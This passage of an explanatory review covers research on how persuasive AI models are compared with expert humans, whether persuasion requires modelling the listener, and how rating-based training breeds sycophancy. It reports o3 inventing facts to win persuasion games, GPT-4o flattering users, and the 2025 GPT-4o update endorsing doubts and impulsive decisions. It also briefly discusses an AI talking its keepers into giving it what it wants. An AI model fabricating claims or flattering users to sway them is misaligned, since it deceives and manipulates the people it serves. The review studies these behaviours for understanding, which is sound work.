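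Supplying information worked best of the eight strategies tested. Moral reframing, which puts a case in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than simply telling the models to be persuasive. So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's experiences and listens without judging. These two methods seem to depend most on understanding people. Perhaps they need more than a ten-minute chat, or perhaps the models used them badly.

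The emphasis on information reduced accuracy. When told to supply facts, the March 2025 GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive.

### The 2026 contests

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, again compared AI with human persuaders, this time much stronger ones. Their four preregistered experiments comprised 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. The first three used ten statements about British policy. A website paired each participant live with an AI or a human persuader, without revealing which. The two took turns typing for a median of 14 minutes. The control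 group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

Each rating was the average of the answers to three questions. The analysis adjusted for the participant's starting opinion, the issue and the number of earlier conversations, since many people took part more than once. It also allowed for some persuaders being better than others and some listeners being easier to persuade. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, all given the instruction that had worked best in 2025, which was to supply information.

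| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and prizes | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour; £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; about £8 per conversation | 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour; the same prizes; about £8.50 per conversation | 8 hours of paid research and about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
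| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour; prizes up to £1,000 | The issues, a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament tested whether a few ordinary people are exceptionally persuasive, as a few are exceptionally good at forecasting. Over three weeks, 1,154 people competed in four rounds, and roughly the top tenth went on to face the AI. They were 2.5 points more persuasive than random laypeople. The tournament winners and debaters earned more per conversation the better they did relative to the AI.

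All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They also chose the issues by voting for the positions they expected to argue best. In 2021, a system built for debating had not matched professional debaters' rhetorical performance. This time, the AI moved people by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters.

An average could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect for each person in the first two experiments. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's, and the highest was 9.9 points. The method pulls extreme scores toward the group average, because a few lucky conversations can inflate a person's score. Without that adjustment, three estimates were higher than the AI's by a statistically significant margin, but chance alone would have produced about 16.

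The AI led on all ten issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Of the listeners who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In 71% of the conversations with humans, the persuader reported relying mainly on stories, the listener's values, or open questions and listening. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones built on facts.

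### Coaching the people and slowing the AI

The second experiment tried to narrow the gap between the debaters and the AI from both sides. Forty-three debaters returned and spent eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them argue with the AI that had beaten them and read the AI's instructions. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

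Until then, no persuader had received any feedback on how persuasive a conversation had been. According to research on expertise, such feedback turns experience into skill. After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. They trailed the AI they faced in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points afterwards. Eight hours is not much practice, and longer training might do more.

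At the other end, the researchers slowed the AI down. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The slowed version had to match the debaters on both measures. Delaying its replies was easy, but models obey instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers reset the target each day:

new target = (E − pM) ÷ (1 − p)

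where E is the debaters' average message length, p is the share of the planned conversations already collected, and M is the AI's average length so far. If E is 51 words and the AI has averaged 57 over the first half of the conversations, the target for the rest becomes (51 − 28.5) ÷ 0.5, or 45 words.

When the AI was limited to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7. The debaters may have been slightly more persuasive per word, since they wrote roughly 280 words per conversation (4.7 messages of 59 words) and the slowed AI wrote roughly 350 (6.4 messages of 55 words). The experiment changed speed and length together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

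These contests bear on the practice objection, according to which people with years of experience in live argument should beat a system that never sees how its own attempts turn out. Even the slowed AI did about as well as the people. But the AI had some indirect benefit from practice, because its instruction to supply information came from researchers' experiments on tens of thousands of people.

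### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won because it could put more information into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. When the analysis controlled for the number of claims, AI and human persuaders no longer differed reliably in how persuasive they were.

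The AI lost 4.2 points when it was slowed down. If the whole loss came from making 12 claims instead of 37, and if every doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount, then each doubling adds 4.2 ÷ log₂(37/12), or about 2.6 points. Each extra claim would then add less than the one before, so a persuader already making dozens would gain little from a few more.

Listeners' opinions of their partners fit this account. When the AI slowed down, their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell only about half as much, and they found it more human.

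The evidence that making more claims persuades people is weaker than an R² of 0.89 suggests. That figure describes averages for 13 groups, and group averages usually fit a trend much more closely than individual conversations do. Nobody assigned the number of claims at random, and groups that made more claims also differed in other ways. Still, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which is some evidence that the AI did not win just by writing more. Liu and colleagues had suggested that emphatic words such as "absolutely" and "definitely" explained Claude's success, but in the 2026 contests the AI used fewer such words than its human opponents and still won.

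The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well than the number of all claims (R² = 0.75). Listeners were also poor at noticing errors. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. In the quiz, by contrast, people who caught Claude arguing for a wrong answer trusted it less afterwards. They were already confident of the right answer, whereas few people know enough about a policy to catch a wrong figure during a conversation.

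It is still unclear why making more claims would persuade people more. Each claim might persuade the listener a little, or a long list might simply look like a strong case. The listener might also care about only one or two points, and a persuader who makes 37 is more likely to mention them.

### Pennies for Save the Children

People can agree with a statement without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. A control group had a conversation about something unrelated. Everyone then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

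People gave 6.6 pence more than the control group after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to Claude, a difference of 14.7 pence, or 14.7% of the bonus. Claude persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more. Participants rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers. However, Claude had been instructed to explain what a donation achieves, a strategy that earlier research had found effective. The canvassers were also working in an unfamiliar medium, because fundraisers of this kind usually talk to people in person, and typing to a stranger makes little use of that skill.

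People can also be swayed when they choose something for themselves. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people each chose one of five books. The share who picked a sponsored book ranged from 22% to 61% depending on the condition, compared with the 20% expected from random choice.

### How long the effects last

Costello and colleagues found that their effect had not measurably faded after two months. Changes in political opinion have faded faster. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

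In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in their contests. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 people rated their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. For this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still 1.5 points ahead. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up. Participants in the fourth experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither Claude nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

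A small effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness toward the researchers. It also counts against the idea that the AI merely overwhelms people with text they have no time to question. Opinions formed that way should fade especially fast, but the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did. Still, 1.9 points is not much, and a single conversation would matter mainly just before a decision, such as a vote or a purchase. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

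Changes in conspiracy beliefs may last longer than changes in opinions about taxes or housing because the model answers a specific piece of evidence, and a believer who has seen the flaw in it continues to recognize it. People hear new arguments about taxes or housing every week. This explanation is only a guess, since the studies also differed in many other ways.

### Paid strangers at a keyboard

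The people whose minds changed had signed up for paid online studies, and people who would never volunteer for one might react differently. Outside a study, few would spend 14 minutes reading a stranger's arguments about policy. The persuaders were all strangers, so the people they were persuading had no reason to trust them as they would a friend or a family doctor. The contests also left out experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians. The most anyone could lose was £1.

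Some of the rules may have handicapped the humans. The website disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers could send far more information than these debaters did. If persuasion depends mainly on the amount of information, such a worker might come closer to matching the AI.

Speech would change the contest more. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, including the time they spent reading and thinking, while people in ordinary conversation speak around 150. An AI would take about two minutes to speak one of its usual replies, and many listeners would interrupt. It could therefore lose much of its measured advantage. People might also gain from voice and facial expression, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political messages were only slightly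 more persuasive on video than in text.

Two newer trials let people talk to an AI out loud, but neither included human persuaders. Moore and colleagues had 24 people argue with a model by voice while reading a transcript, and these conversations shifted their ratings more than control conversations did. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, October 2026) reports a much larger trial of 616 British adults, most of whom talked with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The model had instructions to hold a position, but not to persuade anyone. On a scale from 0 to 10, it moved opinions by 0.96 toward "not far enough" when it held that view, and by 0.38 toward "too far" when it held the opposite view.

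GPT-4o flattered its listeners or avoided challenging them in most of these conversations. People rated it as more persuasive when it did, but their opinions changed no more than other people's. The comparison is weak because there were so few conversations without this behavior, but the result fits the finding that arguments matter more than rapport.

GPT-4o moved opinions by 0.37 toward "not far enough" even when it had no position to argue for. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) found a similar unprompted influence in text. In that study, 4,088 Americans discussed either policy proposals or, in the control group, travel with one of six models. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. The shifts were smaller than those that models produce when told to persuade, and they tended to go in the same direction as the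 shifts among citizens who had met to hear experts and discuss the same proposals.

### Cegłowski's cat

AI systems with no body, face or childhood changed more minds, and raised more money, than people who argue or fundraise at a very high level. Cegłowski doubted that a machine far more intelligent than people could talk them into things, any more than Hawking could coax an unwilling cat into a carrier. As a claim about today's models, this is wrong. Even the slowed AI tied with coached international debaters, which is far better than the cat argument would suggest.

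But his argument was about a much larger gap in intelligence. These experiments can't rule out trouble as the gap grows, though they show no sign of it so far. In 2025, larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same post-training. Among models that each company had post-trained in its own way, size made no reliable difference, and GPT-4o from March 2025 beat the larger GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. In the 2026 contests, the most persuasive model was Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newer ones.

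Cegłowski was answering the fear that a machine could talk its keepers into giving it what it wants. The stakes there would also be much higher than in moving a stranger 13 points on housing policy or winning 21 pence for a children's charity. A keeper would have a strong reason to refuse, and might have colleagues to consult and days to think it over.

Winning these contests also doesn't require much insight into the person being persuaded. A human advocate with time for a dozen points has to judge which will matter to the listener, but an AI that can make 37 in 15 minutes can succeed by guessing.

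## Whether persuading someone requires a model of that person

The persuasion contests invite an inference:

1. AI systems change people's minds better than most human persuaders do.
2. Nobody can reliably change a person's mind without a good idea of what that person believes and wants.
3. Therefore these systems have a good idea of what their listeners believe and want.

The contests support the first premise. The second, that persuading someone requires a model of that person, is doubtful, since a television appeal for famine relief can raise millions from viewers its makers have never met. Researchers have tested this second premise in two ways. Some built a listener that is very hard to persuade without finding out what it knows and wants. Others gave persuaders information about real listeners to see whether it made them more persuasive.

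### A game that rewards asking

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* reports three experiments with a game called MindGames. A persuader and a target exchange typed messages about three proposals, such as options for a school's lunch menu. Each proposal raises, lowers or does not affect each of three things, such as the school's budget, the students' choice of meals and animal welfare. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to pick a particular proposal. The target knows only five of the effects, and likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of the three things.

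In every round, the target starts out preferring a proposal the persuader doesn't want. If the target learned all the facts, it would switch to another proposal the persuader doesn't want. To win, the persuader has to reveal two particular facts and withhold two others.

In an invented round that follows these rules, the persuader wants proposal A. The target likes a bigger budget and better animal welfare but dislikes student choice. A fact the target knows counts as +1 if it likes the effect and −1 if it doesn't. Facts it doesn't know count as 0, and asterisks mark these four facts.

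| Proposal | Budget | Student choice | Animal welfare | Score at the start | Score after the two winning facts | Score if told everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up | Down* | Down | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Up* | No effect | Up* | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | No effect | Up* | Up | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target starts out preferring C. If it learns that A reduces choice, A only ties with C, and the target keeps its earlier preference. For A to win, the persuader must also reveal that C increases choice. But if the persuader then explains what B does for the budget and for animals, the target switches to B. A persuader who assumed that everyone likes choice would hide the two facts needed to win the round. The safest way to avoid this mistake is to ask the target what it values.

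Talking at random rarely works. If a persuader reveals n facts picked at random, possibly with repeats, then

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of mentioning neither of the two losing facts. The bracket is the chance that the picks then include both winning facts. The result is highest at six picks, where it is only 7.5%.

### A target that only counts

In Experiment 1, the target was a program that chose by these scores alone. It answered truthfully when the persuader asked what it knew or wanted, but volunteered nothing. The persuader could see the target's knowledge and preferences on the screen in some games but not in others. The AI persuader was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. The human results came from *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), in which 124 people played the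 same game. In the other two experiments, the targets were people. The table gives the share of games the persuader won and, in brackets, the number of games.

| Target | Hidden: people | Hidden: o3 | Shown: people | Shown: o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A program | 29% (202) | 6% (about 200) | 22% (199) | 65% (about 200) |
| 2. People playing a role | 34% (44) | 51% (43) | 35% (62) | 66% (35) |
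| 3. People choosing for themselves | 37% (57) | 43% (23) | 54% (48) | 94% (18) |

Against the program, o3 won three times as often as people when it could see the target's state of mind, but no more often than chance when it had to find this out for itself. People did moderately well on average in both cases, though individuals ranged from winning every game to winning none.

When the target's state was hidden, o3 asked about it 4.7 times per game and people asked 6.1 times, so o3 did not fail simply because it never asked. But it also revealed 5.3 facts per game, compared with 2.5 for people, and often revealed them too early. In one game, it spent its first three messages praising a proposal because it would speed up AI development and raise public trust, then asked and learned that the target disliked both. It made up sizes for the effects to strengthen its case, but this didn't help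 because the target was a program that counts every effect equally.

The researchers conclude that o3 relies on associations between what it can observe and what people tend to choose, and that it shows no evidence of treating beliefs and desires as causes of behavior. This is hard to accept in full, because to win the games in which it could see the target's state, o3 had to work out how each possible disclosure would change the choice of someone with particular beliefs and desires. That is a large part of planning theory of mind. The researchers themselves suggest that o3 is good at this calculation but bad at drawing out the information it needs. GPT-5.4 had a similar weakness in the hide-and-seek game.

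The weakness may be partly a habit of not asking questions. An older OpenAI reasoning model, o1-preview, also failed to beat chance reliably when the target's state was hidden, winning about 20% of its games. It won 60% when Moore and colleagues showed it an example of a successful game, and 80% when they made it choose at every turn between asking and telling. Just hinting that questions might help did not raise its success rate. They ran only 20 games of each variant, but the gains are large. The model could use the answers to its questions, but it seldom asked any on its own. Models without reasoning training also asked more questions in these variants but still did not win more often, so they apparently couldn't use the answers.

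The program was also an unusual partner, because people making a decision together ordinarily say what matters to them. A model trained on human text may have learned to rely on that.

### Human targets

In Experiment 2, people took over the target's role. The researchers assigned them preferences and paid them a bonus for choosing the proposal that best matched those preferences. In Experiment 3, people chose according to their own views, which the researchers had estimated beforehand from a survey.

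o3 now did at least as well as human persuaders even when the target's state was hidden, although it asked only about 0.4 questions per game in Experiment 2 and 0.6 in Experiment 3. When it could see the target's state, it was clearly ahead. The researchers then worked out how the program from Experiment 1 would have responded to the facts revealed in each conversation. In the hidden games of Experiment 2, o3 persuaded 51% of the people but would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. Human persuaders won over 34% of the people, and they too would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. So neither o3 nor the human persuaders were winning in the way that Experiment 1 requires.

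Human targets were easier to persuade partly because they volunteered information and could go along with the persuader when two proposals looked equally good. In Experiment 2, they made the same choice as the program would have in 61% of games, an equally good one in 20%, and a better one in 19%, so they were not simply gullible.

The published transcripts suggest that o3 also succeeded because it made things up. The game specified only whether each proposal would raise or lower something. In a conversation about ocean energy, o3 told its target that the turbine frames would serve as artificial reefs and that 2% of the revenue would pay for restoring kelp and coral. The target asked one careful question after another, received a confident answer to each, and chose o3's proposal. The answers responded to the listener, but o3 needed to know little about her beyond the question she had just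 asked.

The samples are small. The 94% in the table is 17 games out of 18. The researchers dropped 182 of 413 games from Experiment 2 and 224 of 422 from Experiment 3 because the target's first choice didn't fit the assigned or estimated preferences. When they included these games, o3 still beat people when the target's state was shown, and in Experiment 3 its lead when the state was hidden became statistically reliable too. But its apparent gain from seeing the target's views in Experiment 3, from 43% to 94%, was no longer reliable. The evidence that o3 persuades better than ordinary people is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it benefits from information about the target.

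Stronger models have come out since o3, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of MindGames with any of them. In the closest test, by Slater and colleagues, GPT-5 beat people but never had to ask the characters anything. Newer models may well have learned to ask questions first.

### Telling the persuader about the listener

If persuasion depends on a model of the listener, accurate information about the listener should help and wrong information should hurt. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this in ten-minute online debates with 900 Americans. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4, arguing an assigned side of a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents also received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

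The odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with these facts than against a person without them. Excluding ties, GPT-4 was therefore more persuasive 64.4% of the time (1.812 ÷ 2.812). GPT-4 without the facts raised the odds by 21.9%, and people with the facts lowered them by 15.7%, but both differences could be due to chance.

The 81.2% figure compares a machine with a person, so it doesn't show what the personal facts contributed. That requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. The original article reported that GPT-4 did reliably better with the facts (P = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged a calculation error (*Author Correction*, 2026). After the correction, the facts raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, but the margin of error runs from a 2.9% reduction to a 127.6% increase (P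 = 0.07), so they may have helped a good deal or not at all.

A larger study suggests the opposite. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write a message of about 200 words for each of several thousand Americans. Some messages used up to nine facts about the reader, such as age, religion, occupation and party. Others used false details, and the rest were generic. The table shows how many points each kind of message moved readers, compared with people who read nothing.

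| Issue | Tailored to false facts | Tailored to true facts | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 4.2 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 1.0 | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 3.1 | 4.8 | 6.2 |

On average, messages tailored to true facts were not reliably more persuasive than those tailored to false facts or to none, and messages that used nine facts did no better than those that used one. On two issues the generic message was reliably better than the accurately tailored one. The facts did have some effect on what GPT-4 wrote, because on NATO the messages tailored to true facts did much better than those tailored to false ones. GPT-4 may have replaced strong general arguments with weaker ones that it associated with, say, older Baptists. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that it may be wrong about what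 such groups think, or may treat everyone in a group like its most typical member. Another possibility is that the best case for a policy is the same for nearly everyone.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared four approaches in two experiments, one about immigration and one about schools, with 3,681 Americans in total. GPT-4 sent some participants one generic message and others one tailored message. It argued with a third group over six turns. With the fourth, it used motivational interviewing, a counseling method in which the interviewer offers no arguments and asks questions that help people find their own reasons to change. All four moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points, and none of the other three was clearly better than the generic message. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of 2 points.

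Work on personality is more favorable to tailoring. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* gives the usual argument that a message aimed at someone's personality or motives seems more relevant to that person. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that political ads worked better when they matched readers' personalities. *I understand your perspective* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which personalized messages written by ChatGPT persuaded people more than non-personalized ones.

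### Why the studies disagree

How much a persuader gains from tailoring depends largely on what it learns about the listener. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), which describes a review of this research by Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, notes that demographic facts may be too broad to help much. The results with simulated respondents support this, since demographics barely improved Claude's predictions of their answers. A persuader that fails to benefit from such facts might therefore still benefit from better information. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts accepted much of this criticism and agreed that their result does not prove that AI can't gain from tailoring.

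A study that compares matched messages only with mismatched ones can make tailoring look better than it is. If Hackenburg and Margetts had tested only messages tailored to true facts about the reader and messages tailored to false ones, tailoring would have appeared to add 1.7 points, even though generic messages had the highest average of all.

Researchers also use "personalized" to mean different things. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) distinguishes between signaling to people that a message is for them and choosing its content to suit their motives. Signaling this may win attention without any insight into the person. Feeling understood is also different from changing one's mind. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), charity chatbots' emotional language or apparent personality affected users' trust and empathy but did not consistently affect donations.

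In most of these studies, the AI did well without any tailoring. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that language models wrote better donation appeals than people did at different levels of personalization. In the British policy conversations, too, information about the listener added very little to the AI's persuasiveness.

### What else could explain the persuasion

AI systems may persuade mainly through general knowledge of what moves people. This would explain why generic messages do so well. It also fits the finding that GPT-4 predicted the average effects of experiments much better than it predicted whom a treatment would work on. Such general knowledge is a real form of understanding, like that of a novelist who makes thousands of strangers cry without knowing who is reading.

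The volume of argument may also explain AI's persuasiveness, but only part of it. This is close to the explanation that Hackenburg and colleagues favor. In the debates that Salvi and colleagues ran, GPT-4 had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage. It wrote less than its human counterparts and was at least as persuasive. In motivational interviews it offered no arguments and still changed opinions. In both MindGames experiments with human targets, the number of different facts a persuader revealed did not predict success, and in Experiment 2, longer messages were associated with less success.

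A third possibility is that models do form a picture of the individual, but current tests miss it. The tailoring studies compare a persuader that has a profile of the listener with one that doesn't, but in a conversation, even the persuader without a profile reads everything the listener writes. When GPT-4 Turbo argued with believers in conspiracy theories, it answered each person's own evidence, which required keeping track of what that person believed and why. A profile listing the person's age and party would have added little. The small benefit of profiles is therefore only weak evidence that models don't form a picture of the listener, though it does show that AI can persuade people using only the information they supply themselves.

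In the experiment proposed for games, researchers would alter a model's representation of the other player's beliefs. Running the same experiment on a persuasive conversation could help distinguish these explanations.

Human persuaders also did little to learn about their listeners. In Experiments 2 and 3, they asked between one and two questions per game, and very few of their conversations would have persuaded the program. But when the target was the program and ordinary talk failed, some people questioned it patiently and won. People can evidently model a particular listener when they need to, but they usually persuade each other without doing so. o3 did not switch to careful questioning when it needed to, and most listeners did not require it. The MindGames researchers expect people to have the advantage with listeners who weigh every argument carefully, but have not yet tested this.

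## What learning directly from people adds

Every AI that beat people in the persuasion contests had gone through post-training, which usually includes human ratings of a model's answers. A defender of the practice objection can therefore argue that the winners had practiced on people, so the contests prove little about learning from text. Whether this reply works depends on what the practice involves and what models can do without it.

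### How ratings train a model

Ratings come after the examples of good answers, which people or existing models write, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The standard method of training on ratings has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same message, and a person picks the better one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each answer a score, r, that predicts which answer people will pick.
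3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model turns two scores into a prediction with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose a user writes that her sister hasn't replied for two days and must be furious. In answer A, the AI says the sister may just be busy and suggests phoning her. In answer B, it tells the user to wait. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the formula gives 1/(1 + e^−1), or 0.73, so the reward model predicts that 73% of raters will pick A. If only 60% pick A, training moves the scores closer together until they differ by about 0.41.

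This is a limited form of experimenting on people. The model produces something new, a person reacts, and the reaction changes what the model produces next. Reading alone can't provide that. But the person is often a paid rater who doesn't have the problem the advice addresses, and who approves or disapproves of the text without ever learning whether the advice worked. In the third step, the reactions come from the reward model rather than from people, and this simulated respondent may mispredict what people like.

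Tests on live users go further. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version of a model to a small share of its users and compares them with users who have the old one. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. If users are assigned at random, the comparison shows what the new version causes people to do, whereas the furniture shop's letters could not show what apologies caused. However, such a test usually compares whole versions of a model, so it shows little about which sentence worked on which person.

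### The same tests before and after post-training

Comparing base models with post-trained ones can help separate what models learn from text from what they learn directly from people. The study in which van Duijn and colleagues gave models original and rewritten stories, now also a chapter of van Dijk's *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (2025), allows this comparison. No base model scored as well overall as the 73 children on its tests of false beliefs, non-literal remarks, and beliefs about beliefs. The post-trained models varied widely. The largest ones did better than the children, with GPT-4 well ahead, but even GPT-4 scored below the children on entirely new stories about what one character thinks another believes.

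The researchers compare post-training to childhood, when people reward children for cooperating in conversation and punish them for failing to. The evidence for this comparison is thin. Most of the post-trained models in the study were not trained versions of the base models it tested. One exception was the post-trained version of Falcon-7B, which failed every question about beliefs about beliefs. The base models also tended to go off topic, so some of their low scores may reflect trouble with taking a test. Three of the four base models beat the children in the study on simple false-belief stories.

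Newer studies use models whose developers have published both the base and post-trained versions. Trott and colleagues found that post-training did not reliably change accuracy on their false-belief passages, and one of their best performers was a base model, OLMo 2 13B. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested 17 models on the same 192 passages and found a modest overall benefit from post-training. They also tested OLMo 2 throughout pretraining, after checking that the passages were not in its training text. The table shows how often the base models answered correctly at the end of pretraining when the passage ended with what the character "thinks" and when it ended with an action, such as going to get the object.

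| Base model | False belief, action | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, action | True belief, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

The 32B model handled most false beliefs correctly without having received ratings from anyone. But the word "thinks" had the effect that Trott and colleagues describe, pushing all three models toward attributing a false belief to the character even when the character had watched the object move. Across the 17 models, training to follow instructions partly corrected this bias, and training to reason made it worse. Post-training thus changed how models used what they had learned from text.

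### What people approve of and what they do

In most of the evidence, post-trained models are worse than base models at predicting human behavior, though they should be better if practice on people improved a model's understanding of them. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and measured the probability each model gave to the response a person actually made. Base models did better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The differences were small, with an average Cohen's d of 0.11 for training to follow instructions and 0.14 for training to reason. But the gap has widened in newer models. In the Chinese Qwen family, it grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, while the base models themselves kept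 improving.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) gives more detail on where the loss occurs. It compares 120 pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained version, on 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games. In one game, a seller who knows whether a product is good or bad sends the buyer a message, and the buyer decides whether to trust it. The game lasts 20 rounds, so buyers can learn from being cheated. The table counts the pairs in which each version predicted people's decisions better, leaving out pairs that gave unusable or very poor predictions.

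| What the models predicted | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Choices in one-round games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Even within the bargaining game, the post-trained models predicted players better in the first round, but the base models were far ahead from the second round on. The researchers attribute this to raters rewarding answers that are fair, cooperative and sensible, which shifts a model's predictions toward conduct people approve of. Those predictions work for simple one-off choices, where people often behave sensibly, but fail once people have a history with someone and start to bluff or take revenge. The human players were in fact playing against language models, though they did not know this for certain, and the researchers could not test the largest commercial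 models. Still, the result is consistent with the finding that the digital twins behaved too sensibly to show ordinary human biases.

The effect of training depends on the type of feedback. Ratings of a chatbot's answers record what people like to read. Training on people's choices has the opposite effect. In Binz and colleagues' tests, Centaur, which was fine-tuned on human choices, predicted behavior in new experiments better than its base model did. Training for persuasion can also make models more persuasive.

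### Learning to flatter

A model that learns from approval may learn to agree with people who are wrong, a habit researchers call sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how a slight bias among raters can become a strong habit in a model. In the ideal case, training changes the probability of each answer as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

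β measures how strongly training favors high scores. Suppose a base model agrees with a mistake 30% of the time, and 60% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with the mistake over one that corrects it. The score for agreeing is then 0.41 higher than the score for correcting. With β = 1, the trained model agrees 39% of the time. With β = 5, it agrees 76% of the time, even though 40% of raters preferred the correction.

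To measure how often real reward models have this bias, the researchers took factual questions to which the user had added a wrong answer or an unfounded doubt. They compared the scores of 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that did not. The replies that agreed scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest, so a model often learns from ratings to correct people too. The researchers suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message rates the answer, since that person already holds the mistaken belief.

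OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, which it finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a source of reward. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the chatbot responded encouragingly even to a user who jokingly proposed opening a café that would serve soggy cereal.

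In tests on live users, people preferred the updated version and were more likely to come back to it every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that the update seemed off and too eager to validate, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went by the users' reactions. It began withdrawing the update on April 28. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the version it went back to was also too flattering.

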